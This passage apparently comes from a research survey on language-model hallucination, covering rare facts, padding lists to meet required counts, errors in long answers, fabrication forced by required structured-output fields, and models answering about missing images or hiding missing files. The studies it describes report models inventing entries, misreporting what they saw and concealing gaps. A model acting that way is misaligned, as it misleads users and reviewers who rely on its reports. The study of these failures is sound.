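The benchmark can indicate how models treat real but rare things, defined as those with no more than 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for non-existent things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things, but at only 0.31 with those for common things. A model that readily describes an imaginary conference is therefore likely to answer questions about a real one that rarely appears in its training text.

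### Larger and newer models

Models now know much more about obscure subjects than they did in 2022. By April 2026, several leading models could list real Hackergame challenges from more than one year. Li found that model size accounts for most of this kind of progress. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

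On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have improved quickly. A better method can help a model solve many problems, but the model has to memorise facts such as birthdays and the founding years of sports clubs. Letting models reason before they answered raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions.

Even the largest models do worse as facts become more obscure. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers according to which models could answer them. GPT-5.5 answered 83% correctly on average across the tiers, but 67% in the sixth, and the best models reached about 22% to 28% in the seventh. Some decline was inevitable because of how the questions were sorted. The sixth tier, for instance, holds questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, did not.

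Kandpal and colleagues had predicted that increasing model size alone would improve accuracy on rare questions very slowly. By extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on these questions, although they give one quadrillion in their introduction. Li roughly estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5's score does not refute the prediction, because the two studies used different questions, but a trend from one model family is a weak basis for an estimate so far beyond the data.

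Smaller models still don't know most obscure facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 such facts in Arabic and English. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of the facts in each language, and larger models from the same family still missed most of them. The models also missed many of the same facts. Of the facts that at least one model in a pair did not know, neither knew 75% to 91%, so asking a second model would seldom have helped.

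These results seem to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that the most advanced models had stored nearly all the facts in their test, but those models were more capable and the facts were probably less obscure. The share of errors that come from missing knowledge rather than failed retrieval depends on how obscure the tested facts are.

Popularity may also matter less for some recent models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 entities in three bands of popularity and found that the effect of popularity depended on the model. It set the bands by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity, which measures how thoroughly people have catalogued the entity and only indirectly how often it appears in training text.

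A newer model can also score lower because it refuses to answer more often. In Li's test, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals rather than to a loss of knowledge.

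## Requests for a fixed number of items or words

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to list all the requests in a short email about cost allocations. The output format they described required at least three entries. The email contains only one request, for the percentage of their time the recipient expects to spend on a certain kind of work. The model listed that request, the next sentence (which explains that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess) and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

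Padding means adding entries that do not belong in order to reach a requested count. The added entries may be invented, as "Please reply by Friday" would have been, or they may be real text of the wrong kind, like the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" here. A program that checks whether each entry occurs in the email would reject the invented request but accept the sign-off. The sign-off is still a hallucination in a list of requests, because nothing in the email supports calling it a request.

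The whole email was in the model's input, so missing knowledge cannot explain this error, though it could explain one about an obscure festival or a village museum. When a model lists items from memory, it is harder to tell whether missing knowledge or the requested count caused an error. This was the case when GPT-4o had to give at least 20 citations in each literature review. A better test varies the requested number and keeps the material the same.

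### Lists from memory

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for more facts than exist. They wrote 95 questions with short, well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. No question had more than 10 correct answers according to the appendix, or 15 according to the main text. Each prompt stated that there were 25, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and the model continued the numbered list.

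In its lists, Pythia-12B, an open model, almost always gave correct answers first, then wrong ones, and finally repeated earlier entries. Every model that Ivgi and colleagues tested followed this order much more closely than chance would produce. The way models generate text may explain this. Once a list under a heading for 25 colours reaches "6.", another colour is far more probable than an end to the list. The model has already used the correct colours, which were the most probable.

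Stronger models padded in a way that is harder to notice. The smallest Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones repeated less and invented more. Longer pretraining, training to follow instructions and choosing tokens more randomly all had the same effect. A reader can see at once that a list names the same colour six times, but has to check an invented entry.

Models padded their lists even without a stated number. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the "25" from the request, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as the Pythia models got larger, and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. However, these were base models, which are not trained to judge when to end an answer. Models trained to follow instructions were more likely to stop early.

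Nearly all the instruction-trained models invented more facts when the researchers told them to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. The researchers instead gave the base models three examples of lists that ended when the answers ran out. The Llama models then often stopped and changed the subject, but Pythia and OLMo hardly changed. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current assistants are much better at following such instructions, so these results are better evidence about the order of errors than about today's error rates.

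*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar task in a larger benchmark. Each of the task's 1,084 prompts requests more items than exist. One asks for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", although no continent's English name does. The prompts allow the reply "no response", so a model can decline without breaking the format.

| | Prompts for which the model gave a list | Wrong items in those lists |
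|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 88% |

The first column is more informative. Models that read tokens are poor at questions about letters, so many of the wrong items may have had little to do with the requested number. In another task, Ravichander and colleagues asked models to count the items that meet a condition, such as planets that start with "m", and then list them. Those prompts did not state a false number, yet 63% of the items GPT-4 listed were wrong, close to the 65% above. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the false number accounts for only a small part of the 65%.

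### A stated number of errors in a text

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, so the task did not require recall. A human annotator had marked three to seven grammatical errors in each passage. Yang asked the models to list the errors and told them how many there were. One version of the prompt gave two fewer than the true number, and another gave two more.

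| | Rise in errors reported when the stated number rose by 4 | Average excess over the true number when the prompt stated none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | −2.8 |

The GPT and Claude models reported close to the stated number of errors. When given the higher number, they reported exactly that many in 93% to 100% of cases, while the Gemini models never did.

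One passage contained four errors, and GPT-4o found only one of them, "theirselves", when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six errors, GPT-4o listed six: "theirselves", an article that was not wrong, and four spaces before punctuation that were not in the passage. It still missed the other three real errors.

A stated number can also shorten a list. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when given no number, so even the inflated number reduced its total. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku listed 11 when given no number but only two when told there were two. The models therefore adjusted their lists toward the stated number, and padded them only when it was higher than what they would otherwise have reported.

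Even telling models the true number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. For 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for a corrected text and compared the corrections with those of human annotators. Stating the true number raised agreement on the count by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised agreement on the corrections by only 0.04. A user who checked only the count would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

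The Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt. A strong tendency to under-report could hide the effect of a stated number, so these results do not establish that the models resist suggestion. Yang also leaves open whether the other four models were following an instruction, copying a number from the prompt or using it as a starting estimate.

### A minimum written into the output format

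Software that processes a model's answers usually needs them in a fixed format, such as JSON. A schema describes what the JSON must contain. It can set a minimum length for a list, which causes difficulty when a document has fewer items than the minimum.

Barali and Paudel tested this case with 558 real documents. The models had to find requests in emails, action items in meetings, purchases on receipts, skills and tools in job advertisements, medications in case reports, features in product reviews, people in Wikipedia sentences and direct speech in novels. Each document contained zero to six correct items. The researchers built the lists of correct items from existing human annotations, which they cleaned under written rules. To check the lists, both researchers counted the items in 40 documents without seeing them. One researcher's count matched the list in 35 documents and the other's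 in 38.

The main test covered eight open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 32 billion parameters. When the minimum number of items was only shown, the schema appeared in the prompt and the model could still write a shorter list. When the minimum was enforced, the software that picks each token also blocked any token that would end the list too soon. In the table, *k* is the requested number of items. The first column of results covers only documents with fewer than *k* correct items, where *k* was 3 or 5, and the last column covers all documents with at least one correct item.

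| What the model received | Lists longer than the true count | Correct items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to *k*" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum of *k* shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum of *k* shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Shown minimum, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
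| Minimum of *k* enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

More than a third of the lists were too long even when the model received no number, because of ordinary extraction mistakes such as taking a remark for a request. Showing the model a minimum raised that share by 21 percentage points. A narrower comparison excludes the ordinary mistakes by using only documents for which a model had listed the right number of entries without a minimum. Adding a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a maximum.

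The 90.1% rate was inevitably high, because an enforced minimum leaves a model almost no way to write a short list. The enforced condition can show which entries a model writes when it has to write something. The lists in this condition also missed the fewest correct items, because a longer list is more likely to include them. Such lists could suit someone who intends to read every entry and delete the bad ones, but not an automatic process that acts on each entry.

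Accurate models also padded their lists. Without a number in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate of the eight models, with 14.4% of its lists too long. Showing it a minimum raised that rate to 62.5%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, appeared to improve when shown a minimum, but only because two-thirds of its answers were unreadable and were scored as empty lists. Excluding that model, the overall rate rose from 35.0% to 59.8%. Barali and Paudel also ran six larger models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, on commercial services, and all six wrote longer lists when shown a minimum.

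Closed models may be less likely to pad a list with invented content. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a list with a minimum length and nothing to put in it, and the model made up content to fill it in only 3 of 20 trials.

### Tests of whether the minimum is the cause

Adding a minimum to a schema makes the prompt slightly longer and more complicated, which might cause errors by itself. Barali and Paudel checked this with documents that already held at least *k* correct items. For these documents, showing the minimum shortened the lists by 0.15 entries on average, whereas a minimum that the document could not meet added 0.62. Showing a maximum put the same number in the same place in the schema and hardly changed how many lists were too long, which also suggests that the added complexity does not explain the errors.

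Asking for "up to three" entries raised the share of overlong lists by about 8 points, even though the wording permits just one. Average list length still fell, because models also shortened lists that would have run far past the stated number. These prompts replaced the instruction to list everything, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

Minimums of three or five are rare in practice. Among 9,542 real schemas from a public collection, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of the relevant kind and 0.3% required two or more. The more common risk is a schema that requires one entry when the document has nothing to extract. On 105 documents with nothing to extract, models listed at least one item 34.9% of the time with no minimum, 42.3% with a shown minimum of one and 82.4% with an enforced minimum of one. A model could, for example, list a medication for a medical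 record that mentions none.

### What models add

Most of the padding was text from the document. On a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B reached three entries by adding "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". When the model was shown a minimum, 62.9% of the extra entries were text from the document but of the wrong kind, and 29.5% were invented. Most of the rest were fragments of a correct item that the model had split in two. When the minimum was enforced, the share of text from the document rose to 79.6% and the share of invented entries fell to 9.9%.

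Models sometimes hedged the items they invented. Asked to list five drugs that a patient had taken, from a case report that listed only three, Ministral 3 14B added a contrast agent and a sedative, each followed by "(if applicable)". The patient may well have received both during the procedures described in the report, but the report does not record either being given.

Software sorted these entries and was least reliable on invented ones. Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand and agreed with 69% of the software's decisions that an entry was invented. Adjusting for such mistakes lowers the share of invented entries when a minimum was shown from 29.5% to 23.4%, so real text predominates slightly more.

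An automatic check against the source is therefore only a partial defence. Searching the document for each entry's exact words removed more than 99% of the invented entries, but 46.6% of all extra entries produced when the model was shown a minimum still passed. The search also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, including some summaries of what people had agreed to do in a meeting, which did not need to match the transcript word for word.

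### Ways to permit a short list

Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction to list all the available items if the document contained fewer than *k*, largely removed the effect. The share of overlong lists fell to 31.0%, slightly below the rate with no number. But the added line also led the models to miss more of the correct items, 24.3% compared with 17.0% before. The line did not work for every model. Qwen3.5-27B still wrote overlong lists 42.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% with no number.

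When a minimum number of items was enforced, allowing models to fill spare places with "N/A" reduced the share of lists padded with extra answers from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used the option. Ministral used it often and had the lowest rate of padded lists, 24.3%, but it also missed 29.4% of the correct items, compared with 9.9% when "N/A" was not available, so it evidently entered "N/A" in place of some correct answers.

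Many programs check a model's output against a schema and, if the output fails, send it back with the error message. When a correct list falls below the schema's minimum because the document is short, this retry prompts the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Barali and Paudel sent back, once, every list that fell below a minimum shown to the model, and counted how many lists had more items than the true number before and after.

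| | Overlong before the error message | Overlong after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

The rates before the error message are above zero because a list can be below the minimum and still have more entries than the document has items. For example, a list could have two entries when the document has one item and the minimum is three. An error message that also permits a shorter list would be an obvious improvement, but Barali and Paudel did not test one.

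Reasoning before the answer did not help, and it made one model much worse. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B's rate under a shown minimum rose from 43–47% to 81–83%. A search for telltale phrases found that the model's reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in almost nine out of ten of its padded answers. Gemma's rate rose only from 61.8% to 66.1%, so the large increase may be specific to Qwen. Reasoning models in AbstentionBench similarly gave answers despite expressing doubts in their reasoning.

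### Whether padding is only obedience

One could argue that the person who wrote the schema made the mistake, not these models, because the schema required three entries and the models supplied three.

This account of the cause is largely right. The controls show that models add entries because of the minimum, and that most can stop when a prompt permits it. But no honest list could meet both demands in the prompt, because "List all the requests" called for one entry and the schema called for three. Barali and Paudel decided before the main experiment to give the instruction priority, mainly because it concerns the document at hand, while a developer writes a schema once for documents that nobody has seen yet. They add that if the minimum took priority, any filler would be acceptable, including invented entries.

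A model also had a third choice, which was to list the one request and note that there were no others. When models were shown a minimum, only 5.6% of answers avoided padding and signalled the shortage with a note or a placeholder, although the software may have missed some notes. A human assistant who found only one request in an email would probably say so before handing over a list of three. Obeying the minimum was a smaller failure than not telling the user what the extra entries were.

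Models are much better at admitting that information is missing when asked about a single fact. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports no invented answers in 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the supplied text. The models and texts were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result makes it less likely that padding comes from a general inability to notice missing information.

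### A requested number of words

A requested word count also sets an amount to fill, although no single sentence is obviously the extra one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, used otherwise identical prompts to ask GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Software split each answer into single claims, checked them against a Wikipedia page and then searched the web for any the page did not support. On a sample of 786 claims, its verdicts matched those of human checkers 89% of the time.

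The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

When accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, the number of errors grows much faster than the length. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and each is about 1.7 times as likely to be wrong, so the longer biography contains nearly nine times as many errors. If its first 100 words are as accurate as the short version, the remaining 400 must have an error rate of about 10.5%, almost double the short version's 5.5%.

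Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all with biographies. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, since a model continues from whatever it has already written. A claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported when the one before it was unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the link did not extend beyond the next claim. The researchers then planted errors by altering a correct opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue.

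| | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The percentages are the shares of claims that were supported. The planted errors had almost no effect on later text. But a wrong birth date may be unusually harmless, because little else in a biography depends on it. A false profession or nationality might have a larger effect.

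The second possible cause was how much text the model had already produced. To test this, the researchers requested biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which covered the person's career in about 200 words. They varied the length of the first. When the first section covered early life and grew from about 100 words to about 400, the accuracy of the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life, accuracy rose slightly. The amount of preceding text made no appreciable difference, at least up to a few hundred words.

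The remaining explanation was exhaustion, the idea that a model uses its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later. If this is right, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics. In each of two conditions, GPT-4o wrote 800 words about a person, half on their early life and half on their career. In the first, it wrote a separate 400-word answer on each topic. In the second, it wrote two answers with 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. Accuracy was 86.0% in the first condition and 88.3% in the second. The differences for other pairs of topics were also between 2 and 3 percentage points.

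Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause. The evidence favours it over the other two, but only indirectly, because the experiment measured GPT-4o's errors and not its knowledge. One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. A 200-word biography of an Indian judge, Nisar Ahmad Kakru, wrongly dated his appointment as chief justice of a high court to 2009, although the 100-word version had put it in February 2010. The model could produce a different date for the same event, so it had not simply run out of facts, and the error looks more like a failure of recall.

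If the main cause of these errors is that the model runs out of reliable facts, a given length should produce more errors when the subject is obscure, because the model has fewer such facts. The study did not break down its results by how well known each person was, so it does not test this prediction.

### Errors late in long summaries

Errors can also cluster near the end of an answer when the source is available. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ranged from about 200 words for the shortest documents to 2,000 for the longest. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and used software to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported the claims in each part.

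These are average scores for Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens. The middle row shows a remedy in which the model summarised sections of each article separately and then merged the summaries.

| Part of the summary | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sections merged | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
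| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Llama's last part scored clearly lower than the others, and it also did so for scientific papers and government reports. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline on the Wikipedia articles. Mistral was the exception, although its last part was also its worst for articles of 5,000 and 8,000 tokens. The rise in errors towards the ends of individual sentences in HalluEntity is a separate pattern.

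Summaries might score worse at the end because writers put the main points first and minor ones later. To test this, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The scoring method may exaggerate the decline because it compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several points could score badly. The recovery in the human scores makes it less likely that this explains the whole decline, but the human summaries may also have ended differently from Llama's.

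Running out of material is a less natural explanation here than it is for biographies, since a summary is much shorter than its source. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its own earlier text and less on the document as it writes. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In Llama, the weight on the summary's own text was nearly four times as high for the last sentence as for the first or middle one. In Mistral, which had no consistent decline, it was about the same for all three. This is a correlation across very few models, and the researchers did not change the attention weights to see whether the errors would disappear.

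This account does not necessarily conflict with the biography experiment, which found no harm from several hundred words of preceding text. GPT-4o was recalling facts there and had no document to neglect, and its answers were much shorter than the longest summaries. Merging separate summaries reduced the gap between the last part and the average of the others from about 0.10 to 0.02. This method replaces one long piece of writing with several short ones, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the model became better at finishing a long one.

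## Required fields and missing inputs

A required field in a schema, like a minimum list length, can call for content that the source does not contain. Suppose a company has a language model fill in a form for each customer support ticket. The model must enter the customer's mood as "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated". One ticket records a phone call that nobody transcribed, and nothing in the ticket shows the customer's mood. In a conversation, the model could say that there is no transcript, but the form has no place for that reply.

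Output in a fixed format like this is called structured output. So that the model doesn't have to make up a value, the developer can add an option such as "insufficient evidence" to the list of allowed values, or allow null, which marks an empty field in JSON.

A model that is only shown a schema can ignore it, but constrained decoding, the method behind Barali and Paudel's enforced minimum, blocks any token that would break the schema. Suppose that at the mood field a model gives 95% of its probability to words that would begin a refusal, 3% to "frustrated" and 1% to each of the other moods. The software discards the 95% and rescales the rest, so "frustrated" rises to 60%. In the finished form, this guess looks the same as a mood that the model found in a transcript.

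### One question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman gave 13 models the same unanswerable question in different formats. The main test used 40 synthetic social media posts on subjects such as health and city policy. Each post came with counts of likes and replies (for example, 12,400 and 870) but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting.

In the prose format, the models answered in two to four sentences. One form asked for an overall sentiment, the main themes and a representative reaction, and allowed an escape value in every field. The other form required all three, with no escape values. Usman counted any specific claim about the unseen replies as a fabrication. Software scored the forms, and another language model judged the prose. The table gives the share of trials with a fabrication.

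| | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
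| Four other small open-weight models | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made something up in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 forms with required fields. In one form, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received. The samples are small, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 13% for prose and 91% to 100% for required fields.

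The three Claude models behaved quite differently. Haiku, the smallest, refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Sonnet filled it with invented reactions 90% of the time, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size. The results don't follow the order of model size, which is evidence against size as the explanation, but comparing three models that differ in many ways cannot establish the cause.

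Haiku's results also complicate the idea that required fields cause fabrication. It invented reactions in more than half of its prose answers and in 58% of its forms with escape values, but in none of its forms without them. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, inventing reactions in 0% of forms with escape values and 100% of forms without them.

Usman then added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data, and ran ten trials per model. On the form with required fields, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left every field empty. In a similar test with prose output, such an instruction had cut fabrications from 39% to 4%, so a developer who relies on one could lose most of its benefit by switching to a form.

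### Escape values that models do not use

GPT-5.5 always used the escape value and Opus nearly always did, but all nine open-weight models still fabricated in at least 60% of trials, and eight of them in at least 92%. Usman's summary that open-weight models ignore the option is slightly too strong, because the ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did better with escape values than in prose.

To check whether trouble with the format explained these results, Usman ran five of the models with constrained decoding, which ensured that they could select the escape value and could not refuse in prose. All five fabricated in every one of their 40 trials, never using an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models did use it in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was (Qwen 2.5 7B nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times).

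There is little evidence for Usman's argument that the models could produce the escape value but avoided it wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. Three of the five models never produced the value. The other two may have used it for controversy because a guess about controversy was the least obvious of the four.

The five models had also fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise the rate much. The result is therefore better evidence about small models than about GPT-5.5, which Usman did not test with constrained decoding. GPT-5.5 could have refused in prose, as Haiku did, but filled in the form every time.

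### Closed lists and free text

A second test used 20 support tickets. Each had details such as the priority, the call length and the number of earlier contacts, but the message read "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again made nothing up when it answered in prose or could use escape values, but it made something up on every ticket when the fields were required.

Almost all of these fabrications were in the mood field, where GPT-5.5 chose a value from a closed list on all 20 tickets. For example, it chose "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. It rarely padded the list of complaints and never invented a quotation, writing instead that no quote was available. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard. A model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a closed list that lacks an option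 such as "unknown".

The scoring is strict about moods. Someone who has contacted a company three times about an urgent problem may well be frustrated, and 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval. A person who had to choose a mood would probably reason the same way. But the guess appears on the form as a finding, and someone reading a monthly chart of customer moods cannot tell guesses from findings.

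The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, shows the same difference between text fields and closed lists. When a required value is missing and the schema gives no default, the prompt tells models to enter "#" in a text field and the first permitted value in a closed list. If "satisfied" came first in a list of moods, every missing mood would become "satisfied". A reader would have no reason to question that value, whereas a "#" is easy to spot.

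None of the Claude models invented anything about the customers in any format, not even Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds in at least 90% of trials. When the transcript was available, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so general caution does not explain the refusals. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing an individual's words more strongly than it discourages generalising about a crowd. The ticket form also asked for a verbatim quotation, which makes it more obvious that the call is missing. Whichever explanation is right, a model's result on one kind of form does not reliably predict its result on another.

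### The cost of breaking the format

A refusal in prose is accurate, but a program that expects JSON cannot parse it. If the program has no way to handle the failure, the ticket may disappear from the records or the whole process may stop. Some programs would send the refusal back with an error message, and such messages greatly increased padding in Barali and Paudel's experiment. Usman did not test whether they also turn refusals into fabrications.

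On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This does not match the requested schema, but software can at least read it and record why the form is empty. In the main test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrications and broken formats.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether researchers count these refusals. *EviBench* (2026), a test of product information with missing and conflicting evidence, counts only outputs that follow the schema in its denominator. Applied to Opus's results on the required form, that rule would remove the 39 prose refusals and leave at most 14 outputs. About seven of those were fabrications, so the rate would rise from 13% to at least 50%. Haiku would have no outputs left to calculate a rate from. Readers therefore need the share of valid outputs as well as the hallucination rate, and *EviBench*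 reports both.

### Whether ignorance explains the error

No model had access to what a customer said if the customer's words weren't transcribed. In 39 of 40 prose answers about the same posts, GPT-5.5 identified this information as missing, so failure to recognise the gap is a poor explanation for its errors on the form.

A form may change the question as well as the format, because a required field may amount to a request for a best guess. The comparison between the two forms is better evidence, since both asked GPT-5.5 for the same information. Its rate rose from 0% to 100% when the escape values were removed and the fields became compulsory. As with padding, the model was complying with a request that did not allow the accurate answer. If a required field does ask for a best guess, the compliance is more understandable, but the error still does not come from missing knowledge.

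The argument is much weaker for most of the other models. Nine of the 13, including Sonnet, made up reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. They may have failed to detect that the replies were missing, or treated the likes as enough evidence. Sonnet's perfect record on the tickets suggests it can detect missing information in at least some cases. Phi-4's response to the added instruction is less informative, since a model can follow a ban on inferring sentiment without detecting that there are no replies.

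The prose rates are also the least reliable part of the study. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.61. The wording of the task may matter too. The 39% rate in the instruction test came from an earlier version of the task, and most models in the table did far worse.

Usman attributes the errors to post-training that makes a valid format compulsory but abstention only preferable. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to train for valid format, using tasks in which a program checks whether the output is valid JSON and fits the schema. An invented mood passes that check as easily as a real one. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar incentive in accuracy scores, which favour a model that guesses over one that admits uncertainty. But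 Usman did not examine how GPT-5.5 was trained, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

*PhantomFill* is by one independent researcher and uses synthetic English inputs from only two subject areas. Usman ran the commercial models through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. *EviBench* also counts a filled field as a hallucination when the model should have abstained, but it does not replicate the comparison between formats. The best supporting evidence, from Barali and Paudel, is indirect. The models they tested mostly stopped padding lists when one added line permitted a shorter list.

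### Missing images and broken tools

Models can also invent content when there is no form to fill in but part of the input is missing. In 2025, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, its reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

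OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, the user asked about a missing image. In others, a web browsing tool returned error codes, or a programming task needed network access that the model did not have. The table compares the two models on tests of similar situations. Lower scores are better in every row except the last, where higher is better.

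| | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when it should have, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is large when the test closely resembles the training and modest on AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question. This suggests the model learned to handle particular kinds of missing input better than it learned to abstain in general. GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward.

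OpenAI calls a response "deceptive" if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even without evidence that the model intended to mislead anyone. An answer about a missing chart is a hallucination whether or not the model detected that the chart was missing, because nothing in the input supports the answer.

Such an answer can be correct. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study in which researchers asked GPT-5.1 about images without supplying them. The model scored higher when nothing indicated that an image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. The wording of a question can evidently give away part of the answer. The 86.7% is therefore the share of confident answers without an image, some of which may have been right by inference or luck. Even a correct answer is risky in medicine, because a doctor may take it as evidence that the model examined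 the X-ray.

### Gaps that a model does not report

A model can also conceal a gap without inventing anything to fill it. For example, if a user asks for a summary of five contracts but one of the files is missing, the model might accurately summarise the other four and not mention the fifth. This omission is not a hallucination, but claiming to have read all five would be.

The two failures also need different checks. A reviewer can find invented terms by comparing the summary with the contracts, but to find an unreported gap, they have to compare it with the original request or a record of which files the model opened.

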